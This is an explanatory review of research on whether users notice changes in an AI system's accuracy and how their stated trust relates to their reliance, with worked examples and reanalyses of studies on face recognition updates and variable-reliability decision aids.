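# Whether people notice changes in an AI system's accuracy, and whether their stated trust matches their reliance

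## Trust, perceived accuracy and reliance, and what counts as noticing a change

The accuracy of AI systems that advise people on decisions changes over time, because developers replace one version with another and the cases a system handles can drift away from the examples it learned from. Accuracy means the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Automation researchers, whose field began decades before today's AI tools, call it reliability. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have asked whether users notice these changes, and whether the trust users report matches how much they follow the advice.

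Ruth, an invented user, handles claims for an insurer and decides whether to pay each one or refer it to an investigator. She forms a first answer, looks at an AI tool's recommendation, and then enters her final answer. On Monday the tool is right on 90 of every 100 claims. Overnight the vendor installs a new version without telling anyone, and from Tuesday the tool is right on 70 of every 100.

If Ruth thinks a week later that the tool is right on 85 claims in 100, that is her perceived accuracy. Her stated trust is her answer to the question "How far do you trust this tool, from one to seven?" Her reliance is how far her final answers follow the recommendations, which can be measured from the insurer's records. Any of these can change without the others changing. Ruth may clearly notice that the tool has got worse but keep following it because 200 claims are waiting. Or she may follow it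 less and attribute that to a run of odd claims.

Whether she knows about a change is a separate question. She may know that the tool changed, that her opinion of it changed, or that she now overrules it more often, and she can know one of these without knowing the others.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The standard account comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that covers autopilots, process plants and similar machinery. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of handing the agent the task or taking its advice. Lee and See link the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances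 allow. Perceived accuracy is one of the beliefs that shape trust.

Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and confidence in one's own skill affect the intention to rely on it, as trust does. A person may still be unable to act on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

So a gap between trust and reliance is often sensible. Ruth may check the largest claims herself because a mistake there costs more, even though her opinion of the tool has not changed. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 papers on reliance.

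Lee and See single out self-confidence as a factor in reliance. In one study they describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer of the way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Studies of AI advice have found similar results. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, measured self-confidence by people's scores in practice rounds and found that the more confident were less likely to rely on a decision aid. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people worked on logic problems with advice that was right about two times in three, and those who overestimated their own performance tended to reject good advice (under-reliance). Ruth's reliance could therefore fall because she has become better at claims, or thinks she has, so a fall alone isn't evidence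 that she noticed anything about the tool.

Some papers use "trust" to mean reliance. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, describe an earlier experiment on spotting deception that measured "trust" as acceptance of the AI's recommendation. Other authors call the same behaviour demonstrated trust. It is reliance by the definitions above, so a reader comparing two papers on "trust" has to check whether each one measured it by asking people or by counting their decisions.

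### Agreement rate and switch rate

He and colleagues give formulas for the two usual measures of reliance:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all final decisions

switch rate = decisions the user switched to match the advice ÷ decisions where the user's first answer differed from the advice

Here are ten of Ruth's claims from the week after the update.

| Claim | Ruth's first answer | Tool's advice | Ruth's final answer | Correct answer |
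|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 2 | Pay | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| 3 | Refer | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| 4 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 5 | Refer | Pay | Refer | Pay |
| 6 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Refer |
| 7 | Pay | Refer | Refer | Pay |
| 8 | Refer | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| 9 | Refer | Pay | Refer | Refer |
| 10 | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |

Her final answer matches the advice on every claim except 5 and 9, so her agreement rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. Her first answer differed from the advice on claims 2, 5, 7 and 9, and she switched to the advice on claims 2 and 7, so her switch rate is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%.

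The 80% overstates the tool's influence, because Ruth would have matched its advice on six claims out of ten without looking at it. *Why not both?* (2023) found the same problem by having people rate their own reliance after each prediction. In 29% of the trials where person and model agreed, the person rated their reliance below 3 out of 7, meaning they had mostly gone by their own judgement.

For anyone studying a change in accuracy there is a worse problem. The agreement rate moves when the tool changes, even if the user does not. Write D for the share of cases where the first answer differs from the advice, and S for the switch rate. Provided the user never drops an answer that the tool has just confirmed,

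agreement rate = 1 − D × (1 − S)

In the table, D is 0.4 and S is 0.5, which gives an agreement rate of 80%. Suppose that before the update the tool contradicted Ruth on two claims in ten, and that she also gave way half the time. Her agreement rate was then 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. It fell ten points after the update, even though her readiness to give way did not change.

The switch rate avoids this, so it is the stricter measure. It also needs no answer key. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used the same logic for a chatbot that argued a budget was too high, a matter with no agreed right answer, and counted a change from approval to rejection as following the advice. However, the switch rate is calculated only from disagreements, so the denominator is small. Ruth had four disagreements, so one decision changes her rate by 25 points.

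A switch rate also doesn't show whether the user switched on the right cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from their own, and treat the ability to tell good advice from bad as a separate quantity. Ruth gave way once when the tool was right (claim 2) and once when it was wrong (claim 7, a case of over-reliance). If she had given way on claims 2 and 5 instead, her switch rate would still be 50%, but she would have got nine claims right rather than seven.

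This affects how to interpret a change in Ruth's switch rate over time. After the update, the tool is wrong in more of its disagreements with her. If some of those mistakes are obvious, her switch rate will fall even though she is applying the same standard as on Monday.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose a researcher asks 200 claims handlers whether their tool has changed since last week, when only 100 of them have received a new version. If 60 of those 100 say yes, but so do 40 of the 100 who still have the old version, the 60 yes answers don't show that most users noticed the change. Many people were evidently guessing, or blaming the software for a bad week.

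A "yes" from someone whose tool changed is a hit, and a "yes" from someone whose tool did not is a false alarm. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used for faint lights and tones, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. In the model behind the formula, the amount of evidence people have that the tool has changed varies along a bell curve, and they say yes when it passes a threshold. A real change shifts the whole curve upward, and d′ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. For the handlers it is z(0.60) − z(0.40) = 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. A d′ of zero would mean that the answers carried no information about who had the new version.

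In a more cautious office, only 16 of the 100 affected handlers say yes, but only 2 of the 100 unaffected handlers do. The d′ for this office is z(0.16) − z(0.02) = −0.99 − (−2.05), or about 1.1, twice that of the first office. A low hit rate can therefore mean that people hesitate to report a change, even when they notice one. A study that gives every participant a changed tool has no false alarm rate, so it cannot separate hesitation from failure to notice.

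A question about whether the tool changed should also ask whether it got better or worse. Otherwise, a handler who says it got better when it got worse would be counted as having noticed the change.

### When a shift in reliance counts as unaware

Saying that Ruth changed her behaviour without knowing it is a stronger claim than saying that she missed the update. Psychologists have argued over claims of this sort for decades.

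*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) distinguishes knowing one's attitude from knowing that it has changed. It describes a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high school students gave their opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they discussed busing in groups of three who shared the same view, plus a fourth student whom the experimenters had prepared to argue the opposite. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. The experimenters then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that these were on file. On average, those who had favoured busing recalled having been against it, while control students remembered their earlier views accurately.

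Ruth, too, might put the tool's accuracy at 72%, which is nearly right, and add that she has always thought so. Her perceived accuracy would have fallen with the tool's actual accuracy without her detecting any change.

Nisbett and Wilson's other well-known demonstration is easier to dispute. They asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, draw on an argument from Smith and Miller (1978). Shoppers tend to look from left to right. If they keep preferring the newest pair as long as it seems no worse than the last, they will end up with the right-most pair, and their reason really will be quality. Position is a distal cause, acting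 through the proximal cause, which is the comparison of quality at the moment of choice. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had been comparing pairs one after another.

The same argument applies to AI advice. Suppose Ruth judges each recommendation by whether it fits the claim she is handling. After the update, fewer recommendations fit, so she overrules more of them. If a researcher asks whether a change in the tool's accuracy influenced her, she correctly says that it didn't and that she just looks at each claim. To show that she was unaware of what drove her behaviour, the researcher would have to ask whether more of this week's recommendations looked wrong to her, and find that she could not tell.

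Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, had already made this a formal requirement called the Information Criterion, which says that an awareness test must cover the information that produces the behaviour. They applied it to an experiment in which people pressed a button for the quadrant of a screen where a target appeared. On every seventh trial, the target's positions on four of the previous six trials determined where it would appear. People grew faster over thousands of these trials and nobody could state the rules, which looked like unconscious learning. But the target's position on the sixth trial alone made two quadrants twice as likely as the other two on the seventh. Someone who had learned only this would have sped up, and the experiment would have scored them as unaware even if they could report it.

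Their second requirement, the Sensitivity Criterion, is that the test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Otherwise a person may know something and act on it, but fail to show it on a questionnaire that isn't sensitive enough. Because it is hard to prove that a test is exhaustive, Shanks and St. John recommend making the awareness test as similar as possible to the behavioural test, with the same materials and cues and only the instructions changed.

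Newell and Shanks keep both requirements (they call the first "relevance") and add reliability and immediacy. Reliability means that the answers should not depend on things that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good. Ruth, for example, may not want to tell a researcher that she has been approving claims with little checking. Immediacy means that researchers should ask the question during the behaviour or very soon after it, before people forget.

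Asking people about a change while they work can prompt them to look for it. If a researcher asks Ruth every hour whether the tool has changed, she learns from the question that it might have. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment on learned associations in which people appeared to be aware of 18% of the relationships when tested afterwards, and of 77% when the experimenters had also questioned them during learning.

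Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think Newell and Shanks read the evidence too strictly and understate how much of it there is. In their reply, Shanks and Newell reject the idea that researchers bear the burden of proving conscious influences. The strict standard seems right for studies of AI users. A finding that people were "unaware" is a null result, a failure to find awareness, and a few vague questions at the end of an experiment will easily produce one. Uhlmann (2014) takes up this problem in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*.

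A flat trust rating is not enough to show that a user missed a change in accuracy. Experiments have found that trust ratings can stay level while reliance changes, and the ratings generally predict behaviour only weakly. They measure an attitude, while the behaviour may come from a belief about accuracy or from how individual recommendations look. They also record a level without giving users a place to report a change, and they are coarse. Suppose Ruth has noticed the decline and lowered her estimate of the tool's accuracy from 90% to 80%. If she spreads 0 to 100% evenly over a scale from one to seven, her trust falls from 6.4 to 5.8, and she ticks 6 both times. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust.

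A better test would be to question handlers straight after a block of decisions, using the same units as the records. They could be asked, "Of the last 20 claims where you and the tool differed, on how many did you go with the tool? On how many of the 20 before that did you go with it? Did its recommendations look wrong more often, less often or about as often as before?" Suppose the records show Ruth's switch rate falling from 70% to 40%, but she answers 14 for both sets of claims and says the recommendations looked wrong about as often as before. That would be fair evidence that her reliance shifted without her knowing. Handlers whose tool never changed should answer the same questions, to show how far people misremember such counts even without a change.

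## A face recognition model changed without notice

In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked people whether an AI model had changed, both when it had and when it had not, so their experiment gives both a hit rate and a false alarm rate. The final version of the paper appeared in 2025.

The setting is Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website with more than 50,000 photographs from the American Civil War. A user starts with a portrait of an unknown person, usually a soldier. A face recognition model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user compares them with the portrait by eye, looking for another picture of the same person.

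Providers often make such changes without announcing them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider does not disclose. Only two of the nine AI providers it examined publish a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently points to.

### Eight searches with one of two models

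Mohanty and colleagues recruited 252 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person did eight searches on a copy of the site's search page. For each search, the software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 model, without telling the participant which. Participants had to inspect at least three candidates side by side with the portrait. They marked each one as a match, a replica (the same view of the same person), a different person or "not sure".

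After every search, participants rated the model's accuracy on a slider from −100 to 100. From the second search on, they also compared the model with the one used in the previous search, choosing from very different, somewhat different, somewhat similar and very similar. These options covered only how similar the models were, not which was better. Next to the question, the screen showed details of both searches: the portrait, the number of results, the time the model took, whether the participant had found a match, and the participant's accuracy rating.

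The newer model performed much better than the older one on the 20 portraits in the study. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the correct matches are at the top of the list, was 0.41 for the older model and 0.79 for the newer one. Recall, the share of the correct matches that the model found, rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The older model also returned much longer lists, with about 378 results per portrait compared with about 20, because both models returned every face they scored above 50% for similarity and the older one scored many more faces that high.

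### Hits, false alarms and a bias towards "different"

Participants made 1,764 comparisons between one search and the previous one, and got 48.87% of them right. They recognised 56.98% of the changes. When the model had stayed the same, they recognised that 38.38% of the time.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that participants were better at identifying changes than at noticing when the model stayed the same. The difference between those two percentages is statistically significant, but it is the wrong comparison for judging whether people could spot a change. The same figures look different when both rows count the same answer:

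| | Answered "different" | Answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Model had changed | 56.98% (hits) | 43.02% |
| Model had not changed | 61.62% (false alarms) | 38.38% |

Participants answered "different" slightly more often when nothing had changed. The formula for d′ gives

d′ = z(0.5698) − z(0.6162) = 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12

This d′ is calculated from the published rates; Mohanty and colleagues do not report it. It is best read as zero, rather than as evidence that real changes made people less likely to report one, because the margin of error is about 0.12 either way, and somewhat more after allowing for each person having answered seven times. Participants seemed able to spot changes only because they tended to answer "different". The published rates also imply that the model had changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so a participant who answered "different" every time would have beaten the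 actual score of 49%. Participants did not improve over their seven comparisons.

Being asked the question seven times may have encouraged the bias. Participants' comments suggest that they were interpreting whatever their last search returned. After a real change, one participant wrote, "Same AI? They got the two same matches." Another thought the model had begun to consider "ethnic features", although the model had not changed. People can also find fault with an unchanged system because their standards have risen. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that people voting blind on pairs of unchanged chatbots rejected both answers more often as the months passed.

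### Was there anything to notice?

A d′ of zero would mean little if the two models had looked alike on screen. Mohanty and colleagues list the number of results for every portrait under each model, so readers can check how well a participant could have distinguished the models using only that number.

The older model returned between 4 and 849 results, depending on the portrait. The newer one returned between 5 and 142, and more than 35 for only one portrait. On the published counts, a participant who attributed lists of more than 35 results to one model and shorter lists to the other would have detected about 73% of the changes, with false alarms on about 25% of the unchanged pairs, for a d′ of about 1.3. The cut-off of 35 was chosen with hindsight, and participants had no way of knowing that the length of the list depended so much on the model. But they could see the length of the list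 every time they answered, and they made no effective use of it.

Mohanty and colleagues also planted a second clue. They assigned participants to four conditions, and in two of these one model always came with a 12-second delay while the other answered in three to five seconds. Anyone in these two conditions could have told the models apart with a watch. (In the other two conditions, the delay was random or the same for both models.)

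In their statistical analysis, neither the difference in delay nor the difference in the number of results predicted people's answers. That analysis is weaker evidence than the d′, because the description of the measures doesn't make clear whether each difference kept its plus or minus sign. If it did, a jump from 12 results to 800 and a drop from 800 to 12 would cancel out, and the analysis could have missed an effect of list length on the answers.

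The gap between a participant's two accuracy ratings predicted their answers, but Mohanty and colleagues give opposite directions for the effect. In explaining their methods, they take the coefficient of −0.896 to mean that a larger gap lowers the odds of detecting a switch by about 59%. In their findings, they cite the same coefficient as evidence that people who sensed a larger gap were much more likely to call the models different.

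The most likely explanation is a coding error. If the analysis was actually predicting the answer "similar", the negative sign fits the second description. It would also be strange for people to rate two models very differently and then call them similar. The same kind of error seems to have occurred elsewhere in the paper. The software labelled the first search "Model A" and switched the label between A and B each time the participant answered "different". At the end, participants chose which of the two they preferred. Mohanty and colleagues write that people who rated Model A higher were less likely to prefer it, while people who rated Model B higher were more likely to prefer it. These results make sense if the analysis was predicting a choice of Model B in both cases. But the published numbers aren't enough to confirm either error, so the direction of the effect on detection remains uncertain.

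People's final choice between A and B does not show which real model they preferred, because a single wrong answer reversed every later label.

### Why the ratings moved when detection did not

Participants did not know which model they were using, but on average they rated the newer one's accuracy at 33.62 and the older one's at 18.32. The spread of the ratings is a simpler explanation for this gap than participants sensing a difference they could not report.

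The published test statistic implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points, so the two averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a search with the newer model would get a higher rating than a search with the older one about 58% of the time. A participant who answered "different" whenever their last two ratings were far enough apart would have had a hit rate and a false alarm rate within about a percentage point of each other. Averaging roughly a thousand searches per model reveals a difference that someone comparing two searches would hardly ever notice.

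Much of the spread must come from differences between the portraits. Each participant saw seven of the 20 portraits, one of them twice, so nearly every comparison was between searches for different faces. Ratings rose when people found what they took to be a match and fell when they rejected candidates. The two models had the same average precision on nine of the 20 portraits. Both put correct matches first for five of these, and neither found any correct match for the other four. A participant who moved from one of the five to one of the four would have seen the model go from success to complete failure, whether or not it had changed.

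The portrait shown twice appeared once with each model, which allowed a fair comparison. But the question was always about the previous search, so the repeat helped only if the two showings were consecutive. With a random order, that would happen for about one participant in four.

Participants may also have rated the newer model higher partly because it showed higher confidence scores for correct matches. Each candidate appeared on the screen with the model's score. For one portrait, both models put the correct match first, but the older one scored it at 63% and the newer one at 91%.

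### What changed in people's behaviour

With the newer model, participants made one fewer comparison per search, spent 16.7 seconds less and scrolled through 11.6 fewer results. Their odds of calling a candidate a match or replica were 46% higher, and their odds of rejecting it were 31% lower. Each comparison took 0.61 seconds longer.

Most of this would happen even if users applied the same standards to both models. People have less to scroll through in a list of 20 faces than in a list of 378. A better list also has more true matches near the top, so a person who judges each face on its merits will accept more of them. The share of accepted candidates that were correct was almost the same for both models (80.59% with the older and 81.10% with the newer), which suggests that participants had not become more credulous. The extra time per comparison is also consistent with this, since people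 generally took longer over faces they accepted than over faces they rejected.

As with Ruth, the invented claims handler, people's behaviour can change just because the advice has changed. Mohanty and colleagues did not separately measure how willing people were to follow the advice.

Participants found 62.64% of the correct matches in the newer model's lists and 56.05% of those in the older model's. Mohanty and colleagues call this improvement marginal, but it understates the newer model's benefit because it leaves out correct matches that never reached the list. The older model retrieved at least one correct match for 12 of the 20 portraits, and the newer one for 16. When a list contained no correct match, participants wrongly accepted candidates at similar rates with both models (25.4% and 27.5%).

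Participants who believed the model had changed behaved almost the same as those who didn't. They did not make significantly more comparisons or spend significantly more time. They did scroll through two more results on average, a difference that was only just significant at the usual 5% level. Mohanty and colleagues ran four such tests without correcting for the number, and if there were no real effects, four independent tests would still produce at least one false positive nearly one time in five. Participants also said whether the model had changed after finishing a search, so extra scrolling might have prompted the belief.

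Despite these limitations, the finding that people didn't notice the changes holds, at least for paid volunteers doing eight short searches for mostly different faces. Ratings also differed on average, though better matches, higher confidence scores or both could explain the difference. Scrolling and acceptance changed too, but this isn't good evidence that participants' reliance shifted without their awareness, because the questions were all about the model and nobody asked participants whether they were scrolling less or accepting more candidates than before.

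### When users know about the update

Mohanty and colleagues had expected people to notice the changes, partly because participants in an earlier experiment had done so. In that experiment, reported in Wang and Yin's *Watch Out for Updates* (2023), participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on their loans. An AI model recommended an answer for each case and highlighted the two features that most influenced it. After 15 cases, the experimenters announced an update to the model, and participants then did 15 more.

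Everyone was told about the update and received the same recommendations, and only the highlighted features differed. For one group, the model kept highlighting the features the old version would have picked. For a second group, it replaced about half of them, and for a third, it replaced nearly all. The first group serves as a control because its members had also heard about an update.

In the mushroom experiment and one of the two loan experiments, people whose explanations had changed agreed more strongly that the model now used very different features. In the other loan experiment, only those who had learned the old patterns well reported a larger change. But in all three experiments, the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers matched the model's.

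Stated trust did change in the loan experiments. It tended to rise when the update replaced features most people consider irrelevant, such as the applicant's home state, with sensible ones, such as income, and to fall when the update did the reverse. The effect was clearest among participants who had learned the old patterns. Trust did not change reliably when the task involved mushrooms, which few participants knew much about.

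The lack of change in reliance is less surprising given that every group saw the same recommendations, so anyone who judged them case by case had little reason to rely on them more or less. Wang and Yin also measured reliance by the agreement rate. They could have calculated the stricter switch rate, because they had recorded each person's own prediction before showing the model's.

Participants in this experiment were looking for the effects of an announced update, and the change was in the reasons displayed with each recommendation. Wang and Yin had also chosen the cases so that the same few patterns recurred. These conditions differ greatly from a hidden change in the quality of search results, so their finding gave only weak grounds for expecting people to detect such a change.

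Failing to notice an update can be harmful when the new version makes different mistakes. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that people's decisions get significantly worse when an updated model fails on cases that the old one handled correctly. Users learn where a system tends to go wrong, and after such an update that knowledge misleads them. In the experiment on Civil War portraits, participants who missed the switch from the old model to the new one faced little of this risk, because the new model's average precision and recall were at least as high as the old model's on all 20 portraits.

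### Ten regular users with a switch

In April 2023, Civil War Photo Sleuth added the newer model to its live site and gave users a button to switch between the two models' results. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten active users to keep a diary for two weeks. Each user investigated ten photos they chose with both models, and wrote down which model was more useful and why. They knew which model was new, but nobody had told them how it differed.

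The button let users compare both lists for the same face, which removed the main obstacle of the first study. Users preferred the newer model for 54 photos, the older one for 27, and both together for 19. Seven of the ten users favoured the newer model overall. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that the word "new" may have helped, and propose testing whether people would favour a worse model under that label. They did not log how often users switched or scrolled, so there is no record of behaviour to compare with the preferences users stated in their diaries.

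The number of results mattered a great deal to these users, but they disagreed about whether more was better. One was overwhelmed by the older model's 574 results, compared with 17 from the newer model. Another enjoyed searching more when the right face might be far down the page. This user also found the older model more accurate, and complained that at least a quarter of the newer model's results did not resemble the portrait. Four or five bad candidates are easy to notice in a list of 20, but in a list of several hundred they may be much further down than most people look. A third user saw little difference between the models.

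Sometimes the older model did do better. One user found a face ranked second on the older model's list that was missing from the newer model's list. Bansal and colleagues warned about this kind of loss, and the user could see it because the old results were one click away.

The users also formed their own explanations of how the models worked, which researchers call folk theories, and these conflicted. One user thought the newer model looked at hairstyle first, another thought it concentrated on facial hair, and a third thought it went by the eyes and the shape of the nose. Two believed the older model paid special attention to hats. One user concluded that the newer model was reading words tagged on the photos as well as comparing faces.

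The two models took the same time to return results, but two users described the older one as slower. One of them explained that it had felt slower because it produced so many more results.

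## A decision aid whose accuracy rises or falls in steps

The two face recognition models on Civil War Photo Sleuth differed in list length and confidence scores as well as accuracy. A decision aid that gives only one of two answers looks the same on screen however often it is right, so researchers can change its accuracy and nothing else.

Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang published an early experiment of this kind in 2001, in *Automated diagnostic aids*. Participants diagnosed system failures over 200 trials with an aid that was right 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Halfway through, the 60% aid improved to 80% and the 100% aid declined to 80%, while the 80% aid stayed the same. Participants' estimates of the aid's accuracy and their use of the aid both responded to the change, but the two did not match closely. Wiegmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should distinguish trust from reliance,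 measuring trust by asking people and reliance by observing what they do.

One measure of use was how often a participant's diagnosis agreed with the aid's. This agreement rate can change when the aid changes, even if the user doesn't.

### Three experiments with blue and orange squares

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada later ran three linked studies with a simpler task. Participants looked at an image made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and said which colour had more squares. An automated aid recommended one of the two answers. Over 300 trials, in six blocks of 50, the aid's accuracy rose by ten percentage points per block for one group, from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. For the other group, it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed that they could trust the aid.

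Both groups experience the same six levels of accuracy, which average 75%. If trust simply followed the aid's accuracy, it would rise in one group and fall in the other, but average the same in both over the whole session. Statisticians call a difference in how two groups change over time an interaction, here between group and block. A difference in average trust would mean that the order of the accuracy levels mattered.

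Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these studies, *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability*, with 98 people, mostly from a university's volunteer pool. Participants saw the aid's recommendation before the image, which stayed on screen for only 1.2 seconds, and they never learned whether an answer was right. The squares stood for soil samples, and each block began with a move to a new site. The researchers warned participants that the aid's accuracy could vary between sites, but did not tell them when or how it would change.

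Trust fell in both groups. When the aid was getting worse, trust started high, stayed high for a while and then dropped. Trust in the improving aid declined steadily, even though the aid made no errors in the last block. Performance rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, so people with the improving aid gave more correct answers while reporting less trust in it.

In a second experiment, Rittenberg and colleagues gave 49 new participants an aid whose accuracy started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, but performance stayed between 80% and 85%, even though participants could have scored 100% in the last three blocks by copying the aid.

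Rittenberg and colleagues take the contrast between the two improving aids as evidence that an aid should be about 70% accurate before people start using it. However, they recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the first block, the people with the 70% aid also reported lower trust than the people with the 50% aid, even though their aid was more accurate.

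Both experiments showed the advice first, so there was no way to know what participants would have answered without it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, fixed this by having participants answer, see the recommendation and then answer again, still without feedback. They could then calculate the switch rate, which they call dependence. They recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and excluded the 59 whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, which left 40 in each group.

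Trust did not differ by group or by block, and there was no interaction between the two. The switch rate did show an interaction between group and block (F = 6.21, p < 0.001). It tended to rise in the group whose aid was improving and fall in the group whose aid was declining.

Neither trend was statistically significant alone. The estimated slopes were 0.02 per block for the improving aid (p = 0.15) and −0.03 for the declining one (p = 0.05), or a rise of about ten percentage points and a fall of about fifteen over the whole session. The slopes can still differ significantly from each other because they have opposite signs. If their errors are independent, they are about 2.4 standard errors apart, though the steeper one is only 1.9 standard errors from zero.

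A gap of 2.4 standard errors is weaker evidence than the p-value for the interaction suggests. The interaction test detects any difference between the groups' patterns over the six blocks, while the slopes measure only a steady rise or fall. There is good evidence that the groups' switch rates changed differently, but weaker evidence that those rates followed the aid's accuracy step by step.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people outcome feedback after every trial. People who had started with the accurate aid reported higher trust throughout. Neither group's trust changed reliably as the aid's accuracy changed, although Holland and Neyedli had expected the feedback to make trust follow accuracy. Performance again changed with the aid's accuracy. Holland and Neyedli inferred from this that participants were relying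 on the aid, but did not calculate a switch rate.

| Study | When the advice appeared | Feedback | Stated trust | Evidence on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Before the image | None | Fell in both groups | Performance followed the aid |
| Holland and colleagues | After a first answer | None | Same in both groups, no reliable change | Switch rates changed differently in the two groups |
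| Holland and Neyedli | After the image | After every trial | Higher in the group that started at 100%, no reliable change | Performance followed the aid |

Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, because trust had fallen in the first study, which gave no feedback. But trust was also stable in the second study, which gave none either. Unlike the first study, the second and third used paid online workers and showed the advice after the image, and either difference could explain why trust stayed stable. Holland and colleagues wonder whether committing to an answer before seeing the advice changes how people view it.

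### How much weight the flat trust ratings can bear

The test for the 2025 group difference (F = 28.1) has 452 error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left for estimating the noise. A comparison of two groups totalling 80 people should have no more than 78. The analysis most likely treated each person's six block averages as if they came from six different people.

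If so, the group difference is less certain. In the worst case, where each person gave the same rating in every block, the correct F would be about a sixth of the published one, or 4.7, with a p-value of about 0.03. The difference would probably still be significant, but only narrowly. The same mistake would also make changes over time harder to detect, because it treats differences between people who tend to rate high and people who tend to rate low as noise. This would weaken the finding that trust did not follow the aid's accuracy.

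Other work shows that trust ratings can respond quickly when people see outcomes. In Yang, Schemanske and Searle's *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a picture-recognition task, answering before and after seeing an aid's advice and rating their trust after each trial. When the aid made a mistake, trust fell less if people caught it than if they followed the advice and their final answer was wrong. People who successfully overrule a declining aid may therefore not lower their trust ratings much.

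People may also leave a slider where it is out of habit. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned after each trial whether an AI system had been right, and then reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the report did not change. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may still have learned something in these cases, but rounded their answers or changed their minds by too little to bother reporting. In the blue and orange studies, people rated their trust 30 times during 300 nearly identical trials, so the same caution applies to their ratings.

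### First impressions

A lasting first impression could explain why people who started with a perfect aid trusted it more, but giving every trial equal weight could produce much the same result.

Suppose participants judge the aid by its average accuracy so far. After each block, someone with the improving aid would put its accuracy at 50%, 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and then 75%. Someone with the declining aid would start at 100% and go through 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% to 75%. Over the session, the first person's estimates would average 62.5% and the second's 87.5%, a gap of 25 points, even though neither gave extra weight to the early blocks.

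The two people's estimates become equal only at the end, when both have seen the same number of mistakes. Any difference in trust that remains then is a real effect of order. Holland and Neyedli found no interaction between group and block, which suggests that the difference persisted, but their test may have been too weak to detect it shrinking.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) offer better evidence in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They recruited 116 people, some of whom had studied entomology at university for at least a year, while the rest knew little or nothing about it. Everyone reviewed the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, with labels from a simulated classifier that was right on 19 and wrong on 21. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust from one to seven after every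 five pictures.

Experts who saw the errors first reported lower trust on average than any other group. The running average could also explain this, but not why their trust changed so little. When the wrong labels came first, the average rose from zero to 47.5%, nearly as far as it fell from 100% in the other order. Yet the experts' ratings changed significantly more when the correct labels came first. Early errors seem to have kept experts from giving the classifier full credit for its later correct answers.

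Novices trusted the classifier more than those experts did, whichever order they saw. Nourani and colleagues conclude that novices over-relied on it because they could not recognise its mistakes. Early mistakes can affect people's trust only if they recognise them, which would fit the two later colour studies, where the order affected trust with feedback but not without it. The fit is only partial, because participants in Rittenberg's study also had no feedback, yet their trust started higher with the perfect aid.

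### A switch rate that rises without learning

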